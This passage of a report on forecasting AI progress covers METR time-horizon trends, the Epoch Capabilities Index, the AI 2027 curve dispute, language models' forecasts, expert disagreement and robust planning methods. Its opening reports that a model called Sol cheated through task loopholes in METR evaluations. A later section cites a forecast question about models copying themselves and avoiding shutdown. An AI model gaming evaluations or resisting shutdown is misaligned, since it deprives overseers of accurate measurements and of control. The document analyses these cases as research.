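These attempts are missing values because METR knows what Sol did, but not whether it would have succeeded without cheating. The highest and lowest values act roughly as Manski's bounds, since they assume that all of these attempts would have succeeded or all would have failed. Leaving the attempts out gives a fair estimate only if Sol would have done as well on them as on similar tasks where it didn't cheat. If it cheated mainly when it was stuck, 71 hours is too high. METR could find out by closing the loopholes and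 running the tasks again.

In November 2026, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. It adds much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Citing an account in The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that their time horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

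The new tasks cover a range where METR previously had almost no data, and the exponential trend continued there. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, a task that needed more judgement, its staff found none of the designs useful. The trend for work that a computer can check may therefore not hold for other work.

### The choice of window

METR's doubling times depend on which years it includes. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) compared results from METR's original suite of 170 tasks with those from the new suite. If the doubling time is d days, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(730/d) over two years.

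| Models released since | Doubling time, old suite | Growth in two years | Doubling time, new suite | Growth in two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days | 13x | 196.5 days | 13x |
| 2023 | 165.3 days | 21x | 130.8 days | 48x |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 104x | 88.6 days | 300x |

(METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the longest trend uses their old results.)

The new suite was meant to provide more data of the same kind, and it narrowed the margins of error. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times. But the trend also changed. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. If so, the two suites measure slightly different things, and the change in the trend doesn't show that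 either suite's estimate was wrong.

The choice of window affects the forecast more than any error METR reports for a single window. The interval for models since 2023 runs from 107 to 161 days, which gives growth over two years of between 23x and 113x, while the three windows give 13x to 300x. The variance formula can compare these two sources of uncertainty if growth is counted in doublings. The three windows predict 3.7, 5.6 and 8.2 doublings. If they are weighted equally and all given the middle window's margin, treated as a 95% interval, about 91% of the variance lies between windows. This figure is rough because METR gives no interval for the shortest window, which has the fewest models and so probably a wider margin.

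A forecaster whose data start in 2019 assumes that one relation between date and horizon has held since GPT-2. A forecaster whose data start in 2024 assumes that the relation changed around then, perhaps because developers began to train models to reason. More results from 2020 would make the long-run average more precise, but only results from models released after the suspected change can show whether that average still applies.

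Later models are evidence against the slowest trend. METR's original paper, in March 2025, gave a doubling time of about seven months. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models then, had a horizon of about an hour, so at that rate a leading model a year later would have had a horizon of three to four hours. Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and the estimate was still above five hours when it used only private tasks and was corrected for errors in task lengths. The two faster trends imply about 7 and 17 hours, both well inside METR's interval. This comparison can therefore reject the old rate but can't distinguish between the other two, and it uses only one model from each date. At the 3.6-month doubling time in the November update, the horizon would grow about 100-fold in two years.

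Errors in human times affect the trend less than the horizons. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but the horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the recorded times had a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people. If every recorded time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is too, and the doubling time is unaffected. But an error that grows with the length of the task would change the doubling time. For example, METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, and ErnestScribbler could not test for this with the public data.

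### The Epoch Capabilities Index as a second trend

Another way to check a trend is to compare it with one based on different tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score for each model. According to Epoch AI, the current version uses 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch AI first rescales the results so that guessing counts as zero. For benchmarks with known faulty questions, it also makes the highest attainable score count as one. If a model has several results on a benchmark, the index uses the best.

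The best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report, says OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Naam writes in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's 80% horizon has doubled with about every five-point rise in ECI. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 130 days, which is almost exactly METR's figure for models since 2023.

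The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because METR's time horizon is one of the 59 inputs to the index, and the rule of five points comes from models that METR had tested. Both trends also leave out most work that a computer cannot score. A single index can also hide differences between skills. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra has an ECI of 166 overall, but 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167.

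In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used Anthropic's own version of the index to look for a change in the pace of progress. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data, including results from unreleased models. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

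Several of the four tests are relevant to this estimate. With public models alone, one could argue that there had been a single jump and no lasting change of pace, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Adding the recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that argument much harder to maintain. Outsiders without those results could have mistaken a change in the relation for a one-off gain.

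METR also considered which variables might explain the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it, as The Indian Express reports in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, though with great uncertainty. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. If spending and the use of AI rose together, the index alone cannot separate their effects. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

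The choice of window matters here too. METR warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, as Infobae reports in *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year in that period and by 19 afterwards. The ratio of the later rate to the earlier one is 1.9, but if the normal rate was 12, the ratio falls to about 1.6.

Work inside AI companies provides a harder test of both trends. Naam estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear tasks and faulty tools. The METR horizons converted from ECI scores are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap comes from how METR times its tasks, since the people it pays don't know the code or the project and may take up to ten times as long as an expert who does. The rest could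 come from a missing variable, such as how clearly the task is specified. OpenAI's figures also depend on which tasks its researchers choose to delegate, which changes as the models improve.

### The curve in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, became the subject of a dispute over which curve to fit. Its timeline model extended METR's trend to estimate when AI would become a superhuman programmer. It gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, n doublings take

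T + 0.9T + 0.9²T + … = 10T(1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

This total never exceeds 10T, so the horizon becomes infinite after 10T months. The table compares this curve with an ordinary exponential that also begins with a doubling time of four months.

| Months from start | 6 | 12 | 24 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal doublings | 2.8x | 8x | 64x | 512x |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 2.9x | 10x | 415x | 3.8 million x |

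After a year, the curves differ by about 30%, much less than the usual error in a single METR horizon estimate. After three years, they differ by a factor of more than 7,000.

In June 2025, a blogger who writes as titotal criticised the model at length, objecting that there was too little evidence for the accelerating curve and that the curve forces an early date almost regardless of the starting point. If the first doubling takes four months, an AI model with a one-hour horizon would reach a working month (167 hours) in 22 months. An AI model with a one-second horizon would get there in 35 months, only 13 months later. On the ordinary exponential, it would get there 47 months later than the one-hour model.

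The authors replied that if AI is ever to match people on tasks of every length, no finite horizon will describe it, so growth has to become faster than exponential at some point. That is a reasonable argument for an eventual upward bend. But it doesn't establish when the bend begins or that each doubling should take 10% less time, and those assumptions determine the date.

METR's data could not settle the matter either. In March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted its results since 2019 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which also reaches infinity at a finite date. This is evidence against hyperbolic growth throughout that period, but not against a curve that starts to accelerate later. METR also rejects S-curves because it has seen no slowdown, though it notes that early data are little help in predicting where such a curve would level off.

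Results from new models have been inconclusive. In August 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (2025) reported that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes. A commenter called this strong evidence against the accelerating curve, which put the horizon at four hours by the end of 2025. Naam gives a figure of four hours for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, only a few months later than the curve predicted. Neither result is precise enough to distinguish accelerating growth from a fast exponential.

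### When language models make the forecast

A language model making a forecast must also either extend a trend or predict that it will change. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found in *Is Capability a Liability?* that more capable models forecast worse when growth is fast and the trend may break.

In one experiment, researchers simulated 50 epidemics in which infections grew exponentially until a public-health measure reversed the growth. They gave language models 60 steps of the rising phase, as unlabelled numbers, and asked for five percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th, for values up to 210 steps ahead. They scored the whole range, so a forecast lost points for giving weight to values far from the outcome. Across 27 models, those with a higher ECI tended to be less accurate (rank correlation −0.62). When the series grew in a straight line before a similar fall, models with a higher ECI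 tended to be more accurate (+0.61).

The stronger models detected the exponential growth and extended it further. Their 90th percentile rose with the trend while their 10th hardly moved, so their forecasts were much too high when the trend broke. Both larger size and post-training made the problem worse in Meta's Llama 3.1 models.

The same pattern appeared in records of American measles outbreaks from 1928 to 1962, which the researchers had not selected for severity. Stronger models made better forecasts two weeks ahead (the correlation between model strength and forecast quality was +0.64) but worse ones twenty weeks ahead (−0.41). For influenza, which grew less explosively, stronger models did no worse than weaker ones.

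Facts about the subject improved forecasts only sometimes. Naming the country and start date made stronger models better at forecasting COVID-19 cases. A similar label made no difference for hyperinflation, even though the models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 direct questions. While forecasting Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6 noted that a currency reform might stop the inflation, but it still followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

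The experiments also show a weakness in held-out tests, which is that the scoring rule can reverse the result even when the forecasts stay the same. In a set of forecasts about a simulated strategy game, stronger models did worse over long periods when the researchers scored the whole range (a correlation of −0.42). They did better on yes-or-no questions about the same worlds, such as whether a treasury would exceed an earlier level (+0.45). Converting the original ranges into yes-or-no forecasts also made stronger models look better. A forecaster who tests a method only by asking whether a model will pass some threshold could therefore miss very large errors above it.

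None of the series measured AI capabilities, and Merrill and colleagues chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation cases because a trend had broken in each. The results therefore do not show how often such errors would occur in AI forecasts. They also concern growth that reverses, whereas progress in AI could speed up, in which case the stronger models' higher upper estimates might be better.

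## When experts share the facts and still disagree

Human experts also have to judge whether a trend will continue, and their answers differ widely. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely it was that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median answer of 60%, but a quarter of the experts said 81% or more, and another quarter said 30% or less.

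Across all the panel's questions, disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half. If "variation" means variance, settling every disagreement would reduce the standard deviation by only about 29%, because the square root of one half is about 0.71.

Experts who cannot agree on a model are deeply uncertain as a group, by the RAND definition. Their disagreement is also evidence that the data are not good enough to identify the right model. If they were, most people who had studied them would probably have settled on it, as researchers largely have with the equation for loss. But people disagree for other reasons too, and experts can agree on a mistaken model because they learned it from each other.

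### Definitions, private information and incentives

Sarma and colleagues reviewed forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define roughly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. They conclude that differing definitions explain only some of the disagreement. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because the first is predicting what a model can do and the second what happens after companies adopt it.

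Different definitions of AGI probably explain part of the gap between two forecasts of when it will arrive. In early 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected AGI in about 2033, under criteria that Sarma and colleagues consider easier to meet than many definitions. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave a median of 2050, assuming that AGI arrives this century. Their definition required AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

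In other cases, it is hard to tell whether answers differ because of definitions or because of poor reasoning. A 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues attribute the 69-year gap partly to the time it takes to deploy machines and partly to the wording of the questions. If respondents took both questions to be about what machines could do, their answers were inconsistent, because a machine that is better at every task could do every job.

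The effects of private information and incentives on forecasts are just as hard to separate. Murphy and colleagues find that most expert forecasts predict far less progress than AI company leaders do when they warn that superintelligence is near. The leaders have seen unreleased models, but their companies also raise money on the expectation of rapid progress. An outsider who knows only the forecasts cannot tell which has more influence on the leaders' views.

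People can also be wrong about what they have experienced themselves. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish their work when they used AI tools, yet believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Someone who relied on their reports would disagree with someone who had timed them, and both would think their views were based on the facts.

### Disagreement that survives shared data

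Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive, which private information cannot easily explain. They may disagree partly because forecasting models are so sensitive to their assumptions. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors model, one of the most influential, estimates how much computation the human brain performs and forecasts when developers will be able to afford a comparable amount. Estimates of the brain's computation differ by orders of magnitude, and the review finds that modest changes in such inputs can move the forecast by decades.

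How far the date moves also depends on how fast compute grows. If two forecasters' estimates of the compute needed for AGI differ by a factor of a thousand, their dates will be 17 years apart when growth comes only from better hardware, at 1.5x a year. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the dates will be only three years apart. Rapid growth makes the dispute about the brain less important, as long as the growth lasts.

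The review also finds that single teams or individuals produced most of the influential models, and that nobody has systematically tried to reproduce their results or check their code for errors. Some of these disputes could therefore come from ordinary mistakes. This weakens the review's suggestion that more data alone may not settle them because the field has no shared standards of evidence, though that suggestion may still be right.

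Language models drafted most of the review's text from outlines the researchers gave them. The researchers checked and revised the drafts, correcting errors that included invented citations. They describe the result as a synthesis of public work, not a systematic review. Its statement about colleagues who share data is therefore an informed judgement of the field. An experiment in which people with opposing views try to settle their differences would be better evidence.

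### How to separate facts, models and values

Sarma and colleagues recommend finding out whether experts disagree about facts, models or values. One way to do this starts with an event that will soon be settled. Each forecaster states the chance that it will happen, and then the forecast they would make if it did and if it didn't. These numbers have to satisfy

p = q·r₁ + (1 − q)·r₀

where p is the forecast now, q is the chance of the event, r₁ is the forecast if it happens and r₀ is the forecast if it doesn't.

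Suppose Anna and Ben disagree about whether an AI model will be able to run a month-long software project by 2029. Consider the event that some model passes a test of week-long tasks next year.

| | Chance of a pass (q) | Forecast after a pass (r₁) | Forecast after a fail (r₀) | Forecast now (p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% | 70% | 20% | 60% |
| Ben | 40% | 30% | 5% | 15% |
| Gap | 40 points | 40 points | 15 points | 45 points |

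Anna's and Ben's different expectations about the test account for 15 points of the 45-point gap. A pass instead of a fail would raise Anna's forecast by 50 points and Ben's by 25, an average of 37.5. The probabilities they assign to a pass differ by 0.4, and 0.4 × 37.5 = 15. The other 30 points come from their disagreement about what the result would mean. Their forecasts would differ by 40 points after a pass and by 15 after a fail. They put the chance of a pass at 60% on average, so the weighted gap is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 15 = 30 points.

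So a third of their disagreement is about a fact they will soon know, and two-thirds is about the model that connects that fact to the forecast. Another test could give different proportions. The split also depends on Anna and Ben agreeing on what counts as a pass.

A survey can also hold the facts constant by using hypothetical ones. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) gave 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) the same hypothetical test results, then asked them to predict how much AI progress would speed up and how it would affect society. Because the results were the same for everyone, differences between the answers would come mostly from the forecasters' own models.

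Asking two people what they would do given the same forecast can reveal a disagreement about values. In an example from Sarma and colleagues, a government official and a venture capitalist may accept the same forecast but weigh security against innovation differently, a disagreement that no test of an AI model will settle.

### An experiment with 22 forecasters

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment of this kind that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in April and May 2023. The experiment concerned the risk that AI will cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100, so it is relevant to forecasts of capabilities only by analogy.

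The institute chose 22 people because they disagreed. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two experts in relevant fields. The other eleven were worried about AI, and most were AI safety researchers or generalists who knew the subject well. Over eight weeks they read background material, argued online and held video calls in pairs. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.

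The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate accounted for little of even that small convergence. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because governments and the public were responding more to AI.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding seems unlikely to explain their remaining disagreement. They started from different assumptions. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The worried group gave such arguments more weight and started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones.

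The participants and organisers also looked for questions whose answers would change people's minds, mostly ones that would be settled by 2030. They came up with about 250 ideas and collected forecasts on 33 of them. The researchers scored each question in two ways. The value of information is how much a person expects the answer to change their own forecast. *Conditional Trees*, a related study by the institute, explains that an extremely unlikely event gets a low score even if it would change the forecast a great deal. The value of discrimination is how much the answer should change the gap between two people's forecasts. Anna and Ben's question should narrow their gap by a third, from 45 points to an average of 30.

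None of the institute's questions did nearly as well. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that an AI model had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The researchers calculated that the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 points to 21.48, or by about 5%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* suggests that this was to be expected, because people who disagree a lot probably have no single question that would bring them much closer. If they had one, they would already disagree less. That is true if both people assign the same probabilities to the answers. Suppose Anna's forecast is 50% and Ben's is 20%, and both give an AI system a 60% chance of passing a test. If a pass would widen their 30-point gap to 40 points and a fail would narrow it to 15, the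 expected gap is still 30, so the result would change both their minds without bringing them closer on average. But if they expect different results and agree on what each result would mean, one test can close even a large gap. The finding is therefore evidence that these participants disagreed mainly about models of the world, at least on the questions they tried.

Better questions might have shifted forecasts more. In *Conditional Trees*, eight superforecasters rated questions developed from interviews with experts as nine times as informative, on average, as popular AI questions on forecasting sites. The sceptics' low forecasts also limited how far they could expect to move. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can consistently expect at most a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%.

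The two groups nearly agreed on at least one broad question about capabilities. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the median worried participant gave 88%. They may still have disagreed about when this would happen, but their dispute about catastrophe is not evidence of an equally large dispute about what AI models will be able to do.

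### How past forecasts turned out

Disagreement among experts would matter less if one group had forecast well enough in the past for the others to defer to it. No group has a track record on AGI, because AGI hasn't arrived. For narrower abilities, results so far suggest that experts have tended to underestimate progress.

In a 2022 tournament, experts predicted that an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters predicted 2035. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025, about five years earlier than the experts predicted and ten years earlier than the superforecasters did.

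A more recent miss was on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult competitive programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives a median forecast of 14% for 2026, but a model reached 33%. The two figures refer to different sets of problems, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. The institute still thinks recent benchmark results show that the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

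It is less clear whether the experts lacked information or had the wrong model of progress. Suppose they forecast 14% because they thought the best score was 7% and expected it to double in a year. If an unreleased model had already reached 16.5%, doubling would give 33%, so their model of progress would have been right and they would have lacked only a fact that the developer knew. If the best score really was 7%, it rose almost fivefold, and disclosing the starting point would not have corrected the forecast.

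To test whether forecasts were wrong mainly because experts lacked information, a researcher could give the experts the missing facts and ask them to forecast again. If the new forecasts are close to the actual result, missing information was the main problem. The test requires experts who don't already know the result, and they are hard to find when the benchmark is famous.

The Olympiad miss looks more like a failure of the forecasters' model than a lack of data. Much of the later progress in mathematics came from AI models trained to reason at length before answering, which OpenAI introduced in 2024. In 2022 no developer could have disclosed how well such models worked.

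Several misses in the same direction are stronger evidence of a wrong model than a single miss, but they are not independent. One advance in training can raise scores in both mathematics and programming, making dozens of forecasts too low at once. People are also more likely to report surprising misses. When the institute surveyed its panel again in April and May 2026, both experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a greater impact than they had expected nine months earlier. They may have changed their models or put newer scores into the same ones.

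One success would not show whose model is right either. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, mentions that AI has been used to construct a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow and are the subject of one Millennium Prize Problem. If mathematicians accept it as a solution to the prize problem, the experts who said 81% will have done better than those who said 30%. But by Bayes' theorem, that should raise the odds in favour of the first group's model by a factor of only 2.7.

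### Trends or first principles

The disagreement about models is partly about method. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, Erdil (2025) distinguishes between forecasters who extrapolate from what AI can already do and those who reason from first principles about a task's difficulty and the resources needed to learn it. Erdil accepts that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, but he thinks reasoning from first principles is much better for tasks that AI cannot do at all or does very badly. OpenAI's GPT-4 forecasts fit this division, since the company had to leave out the programming problems that its small models never solved.

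His main argument is that forecasters who start from current abilities keep missing new ones. A 2016 table of what AI could do, by the computer scientist Andrew Ng, included neither programming nor mathematics. Erdil finds the same fault in a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would raise economic output by only about 0.7% in ten years. In simplified form, the calculation is

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.15 ≈ 0.7%

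The first number is the share of tasks exposed to language models, the second is the share of those that would be worth automating, and the third is the cost saving on each. Better data could make all three more exact, but the resulting estimate would still leave out any task that AI learns to do later.

Erdil's alternative starts from the human brain, which he assumes performs about 10^15 operations a second. At that rate, a brain performs about 10^24 operations in its first 30 years, or roughly a billion seconds. The largest AI training runs have already used more than that. He therefore concludes that developers have enough computing power and, for most tasks, enough data, but lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's.

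To estimate when they will find one, he assumes that the search will take more compute than developers have already used (10^26 to 10^30 operations) and less than 10^45 operations, an upper limit on the computation that evolution could have done. He treats each power of ten in that range as equally likely. If total compute grows a thousandfold by 2030, developers will cover 3 of the 15 powers of ten between 10^30 and 10^45, which gives them a 20% chance of finding one by then. He halves this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then argues that the true figure is significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

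This has the same weakness that Sarma and colleagues found in other models based on the brain. If the upper limit were 10^36 instead of 10^45, the 20% would become 50%, and nobody has data that could show which limit is closer to the truth. Not all of Erdil's examples count against extrapolation, either. One is a 2013 economics paper that claimed computers could do only what a programmer could specify in advance. That was a theory about what computers need, so it was closer to the first-principles reasoning he recommends.

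The case for extrapolation is that some trends have lasted a long time. Genewein and colleagues report that computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5x a year for six decades. Over the past decade, investment in hardware has grown about 2.5x a year and algorithmic efficiency about 3x. Multiplied together, effective compute has grown about 11x a year, which they round down to 10x. They also note that the efficiency gains came mostly from many small improvements, and such a trend is less likely to stop suddenly than one that depends on rare breakthroughs.

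Over ten years, growth of 10x a year would multiply effective compute by ten billion. Lowering each of the three rates by 20% would reduce that to about 40 million, and raising each by 20% would increase it to about 8 trillion. Genewein and colleagues warn that errors compound like this, and that scaling laws have predicted capabilities well only over a limited range.

For work that AI can barely do, the two methods can give very different answers. Erdil points out that good benchmarks for remote office work and robotics did not exist in early 2025, and that AI models would have scored very poorly on them. Extending such scores in a straight line might put top scores decades or even centuries away, while his method gave at least a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. Collecting more scores near zero would not have settled which method was right.

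## Planning when the right model is unknown

Developers and governments often have to act before anyone knows which forecast is right, because it takes time to build safeguards and the teams that test new models or respond to emergencies. The usual approach is to agree on the probability of each outcome and then choose the plan with the best average result. Robust decision making (RDM), which Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, starts with the available plans instead. Planners test each one against many possible futures and look for one that does acceptably in most of them. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes the aim as better decisions rather than better predictions.

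### Three plans and two worlds

Suppose a developer is about to train a model and has to decide when to build its safeguards. Dangerous abilities could either grow gradually or jump during this training run. The developer can prepare fully before training, wait until the model clearly needs safeguards, or follow a staged plan. Under the staged plan, it builds the parts that take the longest before training and finishes the rest if tests during training show warning signs.

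The costs below are invented and include any harm the model does. A plan's regret in a given world is its cost minus the cost of the best plan for that world.

| Plan | Cost, gradual | Cost, jump | Regret, gradual | Regret, jump | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare first | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Wait | 0 | 10 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Staged | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The minimax regret rule, from the statistician Leonard Savage, picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the staged plan. Its regret is at most 1 in both worlds, although it isn't the best plan in either. The developer can choose it without knowing how likely a jump is.

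A forecaster who gives a jump the probability p can compare expected costs instead. Preparing first costs 3, waiting costs 10p, and the staged plan costs 1 + 3p. The staged plan is cheaper than waiting if p is above 1/7, or about 14%, and cheaper than preparing first if p is below 2/3, or about 67%. Two experts who put the chance of a jump at 20% and 60% would both choose the staged plan, so the developer doesn't need to settle their disagreement. If one of them said 5%, the disagreement would matter, because that expert would wait.

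A different decision rule can favor a different plan. A developer minimizing its worst-case cost would prepare first, because that never costs more than 3, while the staged plan can cost 4. Planners who use RDM therefore choose their definition of "robust" together with the people the decision affects.

The harms from preparing too little or too much can be as uncertain as the probabilities. Sarma and colleagues point out that the harm from too little preparation would be vivid and easy to trace to its cause. Too much preparation also does harm, for example by producing rules that favour large companies or by deterring research, but this harm is spread out and hard to measure, so a planner could easily underestimate it.

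### Robust decision making step by step

A real analysis replaces the two worlds with hundreds or thousands. It has five steps:

1. List the options, the goals, the uncertain facts and the models that connect them.
2. Run each option through many futures, each with a different combination of assumptions.
3. Find the conditions under which each option fails. With many runs, an algorithm searches for the simplest description of the failures.
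4. Revise the options to deal with those conditions, and run them again.
5. Compare what each remaining option gains and gives up.

The staged plan, which depends on having enough warning, shows how this works. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when its 50% time horizon reaches a certain level, and the developer starts to finish its safeguards when the horizon reaches a quarter of that level. The horizon then has to double twice to reach the dangerous level. The planner doesn't know how fast the horizon will double or how long the safeguards will take. Pairing each doubling time of 2, 4, 6 or 8 months with each finishing time of 3, 6, 9 or 12 months gives the planner 16 futures to try.

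| Doubling time | 2 months | 4 months | 6 months | 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning if the trigger is at a quarter of the dangerous level | 4 months | 8 months | 12 months | 16 months |
| Warning if the trigger is at an eighth | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |

With the trigger at a quarter, the safeguards are late in 5 of the 16 futures. In all five, the horizon doubles in four months or less and the safeguards take at least six months. Moving the trigger to an eighth reduces the failures to two. But the earlier trigger will also go off for more models that never become dangerous, so the planner has to weigh false alarms against late safeguards. The planner could also build more of the safeguards in advance, so that finishing them takes less than six months.

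The planner chose the 16 futures to cover the range of possibilities, without asking how likely each was, so five failures among them do not mean a 31% chance of failure.

Lempert illustrates the method with a study of climate policy that compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for clean technology, both together, and neither. The researchers' model had 30 uncertain inputs. They searched for combinations of input values that differed from each other as much as possible but still reproduced what had happened between 1950 and 2000, and kept 1,611 of them. Emissions in the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten across the futures these combinations produced. Using both the tax and the subsidy had low regret across a wide range of the futures and the smallest maximum regret.

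### Related methods

Exploratory modelling means running a model under many assumptions to see what follows from each, without treating any run as a prediction. The idea grew out of an argument at RAND in the 1980s about computer simulations of war. In 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics challenged the simulations' supporters to predict the coming conflict. The supporters declined, saying that the models were meant to provide insight. RDM uses exploratory modelling in its second step, but researchers can also use it without comparing plans.

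Scenarios are detailed accounts of possible futures. Experts usually write a small number of them in workshops, before anyone has tested a plan. In robust decision making (RDM), analysts test the plan first, and the scenarios describe the conditions in which it fails. An example is "The horizon doubles in four months or less and the safeguards take at least six."

An adaptive plan specifies what to do now, which indicator to watch, and what to do if that indicator reaches a certain level, called a trigger. The staged plan is an example. Planners can write an adaptive plan without any modelling, though robust decision making (RDM) is a good way to find out whether its triggers leave enough time to act.

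So far, planning for AI has relied mainly on scenarios and triggers. In August 2026, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues wrote in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that governments had not yet seriously applied to AI the practice of testing their preparations against many futures.

### Scenarios for 2030

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes four scenarios from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries. Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) developed them in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*.

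| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do many tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human support | Passenger aircraft, whose speed levelled off after 1960 |
| Progress slows | Work as useful assistants with good memory and structured reasoning | Antibiotics, which became harder to discover after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Complete many professional tasks that take people a month | Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years |
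| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020 |

The OECD considers all four plausible. It gives them no probabilities and finds too little evidence to rule any out, as Xavier (2026) notes in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*.

The first scenario, published in February 2026, was soon out of date. By November, the best models could reportedly finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Progress could still stall before 2030, but on tasks a computer can score, it would stall at a higher level than the scenario describes.

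The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five scenarios, from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off". The first version began with five uncertainties, such as how capable and how safe AI would be, and two extreme outcomes for each, which gave 32 combinations. The team removed those that made no sense, which left 13, and experts voted for the five that seemed most varied and informative. The 2026 version adds a sixth uncertainty, job losses, and updates the evidence. It leaves out any action by the UK government so that departments can test their own policies against the scenarios.

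The Government Office for Science also leaves out probabilities, because it holds that more data cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty. That claim is too strong, because each new generation of models will be evidence about which of its three scenarios for AI capabilities is right. But a department that has to decide before that evidence arrives can use the scenarios.

### Triggers for changing a plan

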